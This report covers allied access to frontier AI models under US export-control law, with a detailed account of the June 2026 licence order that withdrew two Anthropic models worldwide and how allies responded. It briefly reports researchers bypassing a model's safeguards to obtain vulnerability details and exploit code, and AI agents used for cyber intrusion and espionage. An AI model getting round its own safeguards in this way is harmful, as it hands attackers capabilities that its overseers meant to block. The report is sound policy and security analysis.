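# Allied cooperation on frontier AI when governments control access to the models

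## Frontier models, the states that make them and the allies that depend on them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities are at or near the highest that exist at the time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, translate, analyse documents and answer questions across many fields. A few companies in the United States and China make nearly all of these models, and their governments can decide who else may use them. In June 2026, a US government decision cut off the country's own allies. Allied cooperation on frontier AI covers rules for developers, tests of models, and the terms on which people in one country may use a model from another.

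The definition of a frontier model changes as the technology advances, so a model can fall behind the frontier without changing itself. Lawmakers want a firmer definition, and some use the amount of computation that goes into training. California's Senate Bill 53, from 2025, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. The threshold is a workable proxy, but training runs keep growing, so models well behind the best will eventually cross it.

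### Using a model and holding a copy

Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model on sufficient hardware. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper on frontier AI and national cyber security, gives the size of a recent Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, as 2.8 trillion parameters.

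Most users of frontier models never hold the weights. They send requests over the internet to the developer's servers (often rented from a cloud company), which run the model and return an answer. This suits nearly everyone, since users buy no hardware and always get the newest version, but it leaves the developer in control. The developer can alter the model, keep records of requests, refuse a customer or turn off the service, and a government with authority over the developer can order it to do so. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that ordinary continuity planning had missed the possibility of such an order. Contracts cover the failure of a supplier but include little about a working supplier that is legally barred from serving a customer.

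The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run a copy. No one can recall a copy once it has been downloaded. A change of policy can still cut off the next version, and China could restrict future models from its own companies just as the United States has. A country that relies on published weights can therefore keep using the models it has downloaded, but it will gradually fall behind the frontier unless new releases keep coming.

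### Where the models and the computing power are

The United States and China are usually said to hold about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index published in April 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives this figure, which comes from a May 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI. That estimate put about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. A later estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records, puts the combined share at about 82 percent, with 72 percent of the AI computing power since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Because the methods differ, the lower figure need not mean that other countries have gained ground.

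Ownership of AI computing power is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent early in 2024. A data centre in an allied country may well belong to one of them.

CNAS credits American and Chinese companies with "virtually all" of the top-ranked models. In Arena's (2026) full table, which ranks models by users' votes, 41 of the top 50 are American and nine are Chinese. The highest-ranked model from any other country, made by the French company Mistral, is 119th. Votes on everyday chat are a rough measure of capability (OpenAI's best entry is only 23rd, which few would take as its true standing), but a rough measure is enough to show a gap of more than a hundred places. Schwab and colleagues reach the same conclusion using training computation. They treat Mistral and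 Canada's Cohere as boundary cases and find both below the frontier line.

In December 2026 the leading American developers are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are very uncertain, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. The Chinese developers in Arena's top 50 are Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the US House committee on China, put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind the American frontier.

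Arena's table lists all 41 American models in the top 50 as proprietary, meaning that the developer keeps the weights. Seven of the nine Chinese models have other licences, including five with the MIT licence, which allows almost any reuse. The highest-ranked American model with an open licence, one of Google's, is 79th. An ally that wants the best model therefore has to accept an American service that Washington can interrupt, while the best model it can keep a copy of will probably be Chinese.

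### Allies, and partners who are not quite allies

The allies in this report are the security partners of the United States: the other members of NATO and of the G7 group of large democracies, the other Five Eyes countries (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with Washington), and Japan and South Korea. Nearly all are dependent allies, meaning that they control no frontier developer. Britain hosts the headquarters of Google DeepMind but does not control the company, because its owner is American.

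The United States has no mutual-defence treaty with the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, but it wants to build AI infrastructure in both. Epoch AI's data include a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is to build and run with American partners. According to CNAS, the Emirates and Japan together account for nearly two-thirds of the money that governments have publicly disclosed for national AI projects.

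A treaty alliance with the United States has not guaranteed preferential access. An American export framework of January 2025 gave eighteen close allies preferential access and capped imports of computing power for most other countries, including NATO members such as Poland. Woodward and Rogoyski record strong criticism from allies subject to the caps. The Trump administration rescinded the framework before its main obligations took effect.

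### Why access became a security matter

A model that can find flaws in computer code is useful both to a program's owner, who can repair them, and to an intruder, who can exploit them. Much then depends on who finds a flaw first and who has the better model.

A joint test of Kimi K3 shows how this looks in practice. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, and CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are government bodies that test frontier models. On 23 July 2026 they published an assessment of the Chinese model, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise. The testers set it loose on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to get through, in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole course once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest of them finished six or seven times in ten.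 The safeguards in Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting the attack. (The testers had switched off system-level safeguards on the American models to see their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have met more refusals.)

Moonshot had promised to publish the full weights within days of that assessment. An attacker could then keep a capable model for good, while the stronger models that a defender would want remained available only as services. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a country is like a poorly funded organisation running old software when its adversaries attack with frontier models and its own defenders have been cut off from them by another government.

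The urgency of this is debatable. The same paper, from August 2026, calls the exposure "prospective rather than immediate", because basic failings such as unpatched systems still accounted for most successful intrusions. It also suggests that frontier models may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If so, defenders need people and procedures to act on the findings as well as access to a model. Access still matters, but both points suggest it is only part of cyber defence.

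### Weaponized interdependence

Political scientists already had an account of how a state turns this kind of position into power. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) opens with a case that divided allies. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions, many of which penalised foreign firms, including firms with no presence in the United States. France's finance minister objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". The sanctions still had force, largely because the United States is so central to the world's financial network.

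Their explanation begins with how networks grow. New members tend to join where most others are, because a service is worth more when more people use it, and the organisations at the centre learn faster than those at the edge. Most traffic ends up passing through a few hubs that no single user can easily leave. SWIFT, a cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks, connected about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Its founders wanted cheaper and safer messages, but they built something a government could use, because a state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out of it (the "chokepoint effect").

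Farrell and Newman argue that a state can exploit a network hub only if it has legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that jurisdiction. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, so Washington needed European agreement to use it to full effect. The United States could monitor the internet without asking its allies, but it had no institution that let it require companies to cut off another state.

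Frontier AI meets the jurisdiction condition more fully than SWIFT did, since the leading developers outside China all answer to one government and no ally holds a share in the hub. The June 2026 withdrawal showed that export law can serve as the institution, although legal commentators thought the action stretched existing doctrine. The panopticon effect is also plausible. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a state-sponsored group using its coding agent for espionage, which gives some idea of how much a developer can see of its customers' activity. A government's domestic law determines whether it may demand the same view of allied users.

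The account fits less well in another respect. Woodward and Rogoyski apply it to AI but note that the hub here is "a handful of products" and the cloud infrastructure that serves them. That difference matters more than they allow. A bank that leaves SWIFT loses its connection to other banks, whereas a ministry that moves from an Anthropic model to a Google one loses the difference in quality and has to adapt some software. The ministry is unaffected by which model others use. Allies depend on American models because there is no equal supplier elsewhere. This is closer to the older idea of bilateral dependence, which Farrell and Newman distinguish from their own. They also exclude from their account ordinary markets with many suppliers and no network infrastructure.

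A good enough substitute could reduce allies' dependence even if users switched to it one at a time. Open-weight models help make this possible. Competition among American developers does not help much, because an ally gains no security from switching between companies that must obey the same government. Almost no dependent ally can afford to train its own frontier model.

CNAS observes that no country, including the United States, controls every input to frontier AI, and that even the most advanced economies rely on chips and chipmaking equipment from overseas. Some of the suppliers are in allied countries, so the allies also have hubs in the supply chain.

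### Rules, testing and access

Governments that talk about cooperating on AI may mean any of three things, and agreeing on one does not ensure agreement on the others.

Rules for developers require companies that build or sell models to assess risks, report serious incidents and refrain from certain uses. A dependent ally can write these rules alone, but it has trouble enforcing them against a company abroad. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, counting the European Union as one. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found were in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires a developer to have its model evaluated.

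Testing means that someone other than the developer examines what a model can do. It needs skilled staff and access to the model. Testers can download an open-weight model, but for a proprietary one they need the developer's consent or a law that compels access. Almost every evaluation body in the same sample lacks the power to act on what it finds.

Access covers who may use a model, on what terms, and who can end the arrangement. The producer state decides all of this, and an ally's good standing on rules or testing does not entitle it to access. British and American testers worked together on Kimi K3 only weeks after an American order that initially made no exception for Britain or any other ally.

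Woodward and Rogoyski trace the main events:

- October 2022: The United States tightens export controls on advanced chips bound for China.
- January 2025: The Biden administration places the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control.
- May 2025: The Trump administration rescinds that framework.
- November 2025: Anthropic discloses a largely autonomous espionage campaign against about thirty organisations.
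- June 2026: A US executive order creates a standing process for government review of frontier models before release.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department requires licences for foreign access to two Anthropic models, and Anthropic disables them worldwide.
- 1 July 2026: Anthropic restores international access to the more widely used of the two.
- 23 July 2026: AISI and CAISI publish their joint assessment of Kimi K3.

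## How US export-control law reaches an AI model

In June 2026, Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, cut allied users off from Anthropic's models by ordering it in a letter about export licences. He issued the letter under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Lawyers disagree about whether that law applies when someone abroad types a question into a model running on a US server, and no court has settled the matter.

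### The act and the regulations

Congress gave the President power to control exports of "items", a word that covers goods, software and technology. Sending an item out of the United States in any manner is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country also counts, and lawyers call this a deemed export. Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code (2021), a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident (green-card holder) or a protected individual such as a refugee. Foreign governments and most foreign companies count too. The definition has no exemption for allies, so any difference in how Washington treats a British official and a Russian one has to come from the licensing rules.

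In the act's statement of policy, Congress wrote that export controls work best when several countries apply them, and that they should help American forces operate alongside NATO and other close allies. It also provided that officials may use the act's powers only to further all its stated objectives. An ally has no obvious way to hold officials to this, because Congress exempted export controls from most ordinary administrative procedure law. Under the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) section, Commerce does not have to invite public comment on a new control, and the usual route to judicial review is unavailable. The Administrative Conference of the United States concluded in 1991 that a similar exemption in the previous statute made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable".

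The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system through rules called the Export Administration Regulations. They include the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a classification number. The Secretary of Commerce maintains the list in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments. BIS ordinarily publishes changes to the list, so a company can look up its product and see whether it needs a licence for a given country.

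The exporter applies for the licence, and the foreign customer has no formal part in the process. State, Defense and Energy review the application alongside Commerce. Congress set a target of about 30 days for a decision and required the government to give reasons for a refusal. A company that wilfully exports without a required licence faces a fine of up to $1 million, and an individual can also go to prison for up to 20 years. Civil fines for each violation can reach $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

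An applicant who loses can appeal within the department. The *Appeals and Judicial Review* rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let anyone "directly and adversely affected" by a BIS action ask the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, to reconsider it. Some types of action cannot be appealed this way. The appeal must arrive within 45 days of the date on BIS's written notice.

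Deemed exports follow the same licensing procedure but are easier to commit by accident. If a Californian laboratory shows controlled designs to a French employee on a work visa, it has in law exported them to France. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends no warning, and the employer must work out whether it needs a licence. BIS's *Export* rule limits deemed exports to technology and source code, and expressly excludes object code, the machine-readable form in which a program runs. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Release* section, a release happens when an inspection reveals the technology or source code to a foreign person, or when people exchange it in speech or writing.

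### The is-informed letter

BIS can impose a licence requirement without amending the control list. The act lets it inform a person "individually by specific notice" that a licence is necessary, which BIS does with an is-informed letter. The requirement binds the company as soon as it receives the letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the government does not publish these letters. Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before issuing public rules. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Nvidia received such letters as recently as 2025.

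Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary, told a House committee in July 2026 that an is-informed letter does not need the formal sign-off from State, Defense and Energy that a licence does. He said the Anthropic letter had gone through no interagency review and had required none (S&P Global, 2026). The State Department, which has to explain American policy to allied governments, therefore has no guaranteed say in a letter that cuts them off. The allied customer gets no notice. The internal appeal also looks weak in this case, because Lutnick signed the letter and the Under Secretary works for him.

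### From chips to weights

American export controls on AI began with hardware. The Commerce Department restricted advanced chips bound for China in October 2022 and revised the rules a year later. Chips suit export law well because they are physical objects shipped across a border to an identifiable buyer.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went further with the AI Diffusion Framework, which put model weights on the control list for the first time. A new classification, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. According to JD Supra, exporting these weights anywhere would have required a licence unless an exception applied. One broad exception allowed companies with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries to export the weights without applying for a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. Sandler, Travis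 & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* also describes a provision that covered certain weights produced abroad if the developer had used advanced chips made with American technology. If an ally had trained its own frontier model on such chips, the weights could therefore have been subject to American law.

The same rule sorted countries into three groups for chips. Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models* lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany and Japan among the eighteen favoured partners. Britain, South Korea and Taiwan were also included. Countries such as China and Russia stayed under existing restrictions. The rest received national quotas, which Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) calls unprecedented.

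Only ten of the eighteen were in the European Union, so the other seventeen member states, including Poland, had caps. The European Commission objected to this unequal treatment of its members. The division conflicted with the EU's single market, in which goods move freely, because American law treats a shipment of chips from Germany to Poland as a re-export.

The framework did not control the use of hosted models, so ordinary users, such as a Polish company sending queries to an American model, were unaffected. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, which it said would have "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the outcome as a policy of non-enforcement. Either way, Commerce had no working entry on the control list for frontier models when it decided to act against two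 of them a year later.

### From weights to a running service

The letter of 12 June 2026 required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement applied "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

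Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first is the 2018 act's section on emerging technologies essential to national security, which permits interim controls, including by informing a person that a licence is required. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The second is a regulation against helping foreign military intelligence. The text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security lets the agency require a licence for specific exports where there is an "unacceptable risk" of use by, or diversion to, the military intelligence services of a short list of countries including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela.

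No ally is on that list, yet the letter covered them all. The regulation also directs officials to review applications with a presumption of denial. Read literally, a French hospital's access would have started from a presumption against it, under a rule aimed at organisations such as Russia's GRU. (Commerce might have been more lenient in practice, since it also relied on the emerging-technology section.)

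According to Mayer Brown, the letter departed from Commerce's past practice in two other ways. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also consistently held that using software on a remote server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. BIS took that position in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website when the letter was sent. Companies around the world had relied on that position when building their services.

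Suppose three engineers at the same company each ask Fable 5 to check the same code. One is a French citizen in Paris, one is a French citizen working in California on a temporary visa, and one is a US citizen in Paris. In each case, Anthropic would be responsible for obtaining any licence, but whether it needs one depends on how the order is interpreted.

| Engineer | Wording of the letter | Anthropic's public account of it | BIS's earlier opinions |
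|---|---|---|---|
| French citizen in Paris | Licence needed | Licence needed | No licence |
| French citizen in California | Licence needed | Licence needed | No licence |
| US citizen in Paris | Licence needed | No licence | No licence |

The French engineer in Paris is both a foreign person and in a foreign destination. The French engineer in California is a foreign person in the United States, so the query counts as a deemed export under the letter. It would not if the engineer had a green card, because permanent residents are not foreign persons. The order also covers the US citizen in Paris, because its wording includes any destination abroad. Anthropic described the order as a ban on access by foreign nationals, which would not have applied to this engineer.

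Anthropic could have blocked many users in Paris by location, though some could have disguised where they were. Location would not have distinguished the French engineer in California from an American colleague in the same office. To block only the engineer, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's citizenship and immigration status, which it could not check reliably at short notice.

Individual accounts are only part of the difficulty, because many requests come from other companies' software, which calls the model automatically on behalf of its own users, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic may see only the corporate customer, and a single connection can serve staff of many nationalities. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply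 and that each forbidden query was potentially a separate violation. Shutting everyone out was the only response certain to comply. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. A company with such data could obey a future order by dropping its foreign users and keeping its American ones, which would make the next order easier for Washington to issue.

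### Whether the letter was lawful

The case for the letter begins with the breadth of the act, in which Congress let BIS impose requirements by individual notice and exempted it from the usual rulemaking steps. Three days after the letter, before its text was public, Rozenshtein (2026) found the authority at least plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The analysis distinguishes three things Commerce might control: the weights, the model's outputs and access to the running model.

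Weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's own foreign employees, including some of the researchers the company would need to fix the problem that worried the government.

A more ambitious argument is that a model's outputs can themselves be controlled exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. If a model writes instructions for making or operating a controlled cyber weapon and sends them to a user in Paris, controlled information has arguably left the country. This could justify blocking dangerous answers. Rozenshtein argues that to justify blocking all answers, the government would need to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate the dangerous ones from the rest, a point the two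 sides disputed.

There is also an argument for the letter's geographical reach. The military-intelligence regulation covers diversion as well as direct use, and a control that stopped at China's border would be easy to evade, since a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company in France. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of foreign military use a factual basis, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. The regulation's phrase "specific exports" also fits poorly with a requirement that covers every query from every foreigner.

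The government's case is weakest on access. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* details the objection. A deemed export requires a release of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. A person who queries Fable 5 sees an answer but learns nothing directly about the weights, architecture or source code.

Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means collecting many of its answers and training another model on them. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code. A skilled engineer can laboriously do that, but the regulations do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility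 of distillation should count for more. This comparison helps the French engineer in California more than the one in Paris, because sending software abroad is an export even in object form. For the engineer in Paris, the better argument is that the software never left the American server.

Congress has also acted as though the power did not exist. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes an earlier version of that bill and another that would have given BIS authority over exports of certain AI systems. These bills do not prove that the power was absent, since a legislature may pass a law simply to remove doubt, but together with the three BIS opinions they make it harder for the government to argue that the power existed.

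Another objection is procedural. Under the emerging-technology section, which FindLaw reproduces, the interim controls apply to technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether that process had taken place. Kessler's answer that "is-informed" letters need no interagency review does not explain how the models came to qualify as an identified technology. This may be the government's most serious problem, because the requirement comes from the provision that Lutnick cited.

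Once the government identifies an emerging technology, the section also requires the Secretary of State to propose adding it to the control lists that the United States maintains jointly with other countries. If those countries have not agreed to add it after three years, officials may reconsider whether a unilateral control is still worthwhile. The procedure Congress designed would thus have brought allied governments into the discussion as fellow regulators.

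Free-speech protections might also apply. The regulations exempt published information, and a separate statute on economic sanctions bars controls on "informational materials". According to the Harvard essay, the export regulations lack such a bar. However, the 2018 act says officials may not use it to control items protected by the sanctions statute, with certain exceptions, and repeats this in its emerging-technology section. Whether an AI service qualifies as informational material is untested.

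Commerce had more conventional options. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and place models with those features in 0Y521, a temporary category of the control list, so that developers could read the criteria in advance. The Treasury's sanctions powers already cover some cloud services to Russia, but they are subject to the limit on informational materials and have no close equivalent of the is-informed letter.

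On balance, the letter had a fairly strong legal basis for keeping foreign employees away from the weights, but a weak one for keeping ordinary foreign customers away from the service. Allied users were in the second group, but the weak legal basis did little to help them. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued that the directive went beyond the statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The act's exemption from ordinary review does not clearly exclude such a claim. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records, so the court never ruled on the claim.

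Commerce can still use the same theory. Lutnick lifted the requirement on 30 June, but the withdrawal letter reserved a right to reimpose it. According to Spencer Fane, the letter contained no criteria for doing so and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. In planning for the next few years, an ally that depends on US models should assume that another letter imposing such a requirement would take effect within hours and that litigation would take much longer.

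### Remote use of chips

Remote access raises a similar problem for chips. A Chinese company can rent time on restricted American chips through a cloud service without importing them. The American Action Forum describes this as a gap in the controls, and the Remote Access Security Act would close it by bringing remote use under export law.

Commerce can also require a licence for the chips themselves. They are undoubtedly items under the 2018 act, which lets officials put conditions on a licence. A licence for chips bound for a data centre abroad could therefore limit who rents them, and Commerce would not have to show that renting a processor over the internet is itself an export. This measure would have a firmer legal basis than the June letter.

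Data centre operators in partner countries would have to do much of the work. An operator that buys advanced American chips would need to know which of its customers are Chinese companies and how much computing power they use. An operator in Japan or the Emirates could avoid these checks by turning Chinese customers away, but it would then lose revenue because of American law. Allies' own use of the chips would not have to change, but they could lose indirectly if Chinese developers had less computing power to develop the open-weight models that allies can keep.

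### Why published weights escape

Most of these tools no longer apply once a developer publishes a model's weights. The regulations do not cover software or information that its owner has made available to the public without restriction. The Diffusion Framework likewise left open-weight models out of classification 4E091, even those above the training threshold.

Published weights are also hard to license in practice, because a licensing system needs an exporter who can apply for permission and whom the government can punish for going ahead without it. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy them across a border without involving the developer. If the developer is Chinese, the US government may never have had jurisdiction over the model.

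Commerce could still try to stop an American company before it publishes a model, although such an order would invite a free-speech challenge. It can also control the hardware. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can reduce those risks if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. For an ally that wants to run a downloaded model of Kimi K3's size, the obvious chokepoint is the supply of advanced chips, most of which come from American companies and remain under American export control.

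## The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models and the allied response

For about two months before Lutnick's letter of 12 June, Anthropic itself chose which foreign organisations could use its strongest model. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company kept the model off general sale because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

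### Project Glasswing and the first dispute over access

Anthropic instead offered the preview to selected companies and agencies under a programme called Project Glasswing. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) explains that members were to use it to repair vulnerabilities in their own systems and browsers. This gave defenders a head start on attackers. Outsiders benefited too, since a repair to a popular browser protects everyone who installs the update. The programme did much less for, say, a national tax office running its own software that no member examined.

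American agencies, including the National Security Agency, were soon testing the model. In one government test, it found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Politico's reporting. European governments and EU institutions also pressed for access, but at first only a few countries, including Britain, could even run evaluations.

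On 2 June, Anthropic announced plans to extend access to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. The same day, the White House published an executive order asking developers to show the government their most capable models before anyone else saw them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, presents the timing as significant because the company was trying to make amends with European organisations just as Washington was seeking first access to new models.

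### The launch and the order

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work. This account comes from *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published when the dispute ended.

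According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total helping it attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested the model and approved it for launch (The Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*). But an administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). The last two accounts rest on anonymous sources, and they could both be true if the testers were satisfied and other officials were not.

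Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June (11:21 p.m. in Paris). The company could not tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available, so any Glasswing partner still using the April preview should have been able to continue, though officials and reporters mostly referred to "Mythos" without specifying the version.

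### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify some software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon took the findings to Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then spoke to US officials on the day of the order, although the Financial Times reported that he had raised concerns about frontier models in general.

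In his letter, Lutnick cited a fear that the models could end up with the intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) recounts that American officials had already worried that Anthropic had released Mythos to organisations too closely linked to China, reportedly meaning a telecoms provider in South Korea, a US ally.

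The official who spoke to Axios also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security apparatus, which might take a few weeks.

These reasons required different remedies. A better safeguard would address the Amazon finding, and customer checks would address diversion to foreign services. Hardening American systems would take time. An allied government could not repair Fable 5 or speed up American network upgrades, but it could offer to vet its own companies and agencies, and allied diplomacy soon moved toward such offers.

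Anthropic replied on the evening of the order that the finding was too narrow to justify recalling a commercial model. It said that the government had given only verbal evidence and that the vulnerabilities were minor, already known, and within reach of other public models. It warned that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, provided it used a fair and transparent statutory process.

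By 30 June Anthropic had test results to support the claim about other models. Three less capable models (its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7) identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Anthropic then tested whether eight models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration, and all eight did. Kimi K2.7 is Chinese and freely available, so if the results are right, the order did nothing to keep this particular capability from Chinese or Russian intelligence.

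Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion and ran the tests itself. The results also cover only what appeared in the Amazon report, and officials on 12 June could reasonably have wondered what else the same technique might unlock. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, and that CAISI's researchers, who tested the old and new safeguards, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's agreement is stronger evidence than the company's word because CAISI is part of the department that imposed the controls, although Anthropic is the one reporting it. On this evidence, a pause of a few days to study the report looks defensible. A worldwide licence requirement that lasted until the end of the month is harder to defend, particularly as the government left OpenAI's comparable models alone.

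Some observers suspected a political motive for the June order. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The administration said the order was unrelated, but Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, weakened that claim by writing on X that "every passing day" vindicated the decision to throw the company out. The motive matters to allies because they can prepare for a security rule by improving their own security, but they cannot prepare for a quarrel between the White House and a supplier.

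### Britain asks for an exemption

Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend lobbying the White House to restore British access. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of this, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) reports that another American official, speaking to the New York Post, called an exemption for any country "completely illogical". Neither official spoke on the record, but no ally received an exemption while the order stood.

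The official's objection makes some sense if the concern was diversion. But it applies equally to a large American company with offices abroad, and two weeks later Commerce exempted more than a hundred American institutions.

Britain had a better claim to access than most allies because its government, through AISI, had helped test the safeguards on Fable 5, which British citizens then could not use. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, treated the loss of access as a defence matter, because frontier AI now plays a part in cyber security, in drones and in the defences against them.

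The withdrawal probably did less immediate practical damage than some reports implied. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few hospitals can have come to depend on it, although The Next Web wrote that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built it into their work and lost it without warning. They could also go back to Anthropic's earlier models. British users mainly lost the advantage of having the newest model, and any confidence that they would keep it.

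### What the European Union had, and what it lost

Accounts conflict on whether the EU had access to Anthropic's latest models before the order. Just after the order, the Financial Times described the European Commission as having "recently gained access" to them. Chatham House wrote that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and that the EU lost it days later. But on 1 July, with the controls lifted, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission looked forward to "intensifying" its discussions with Anthropic to gain access to Mythos. In the meantime, the Commission had GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of an OpenAI model for security work.

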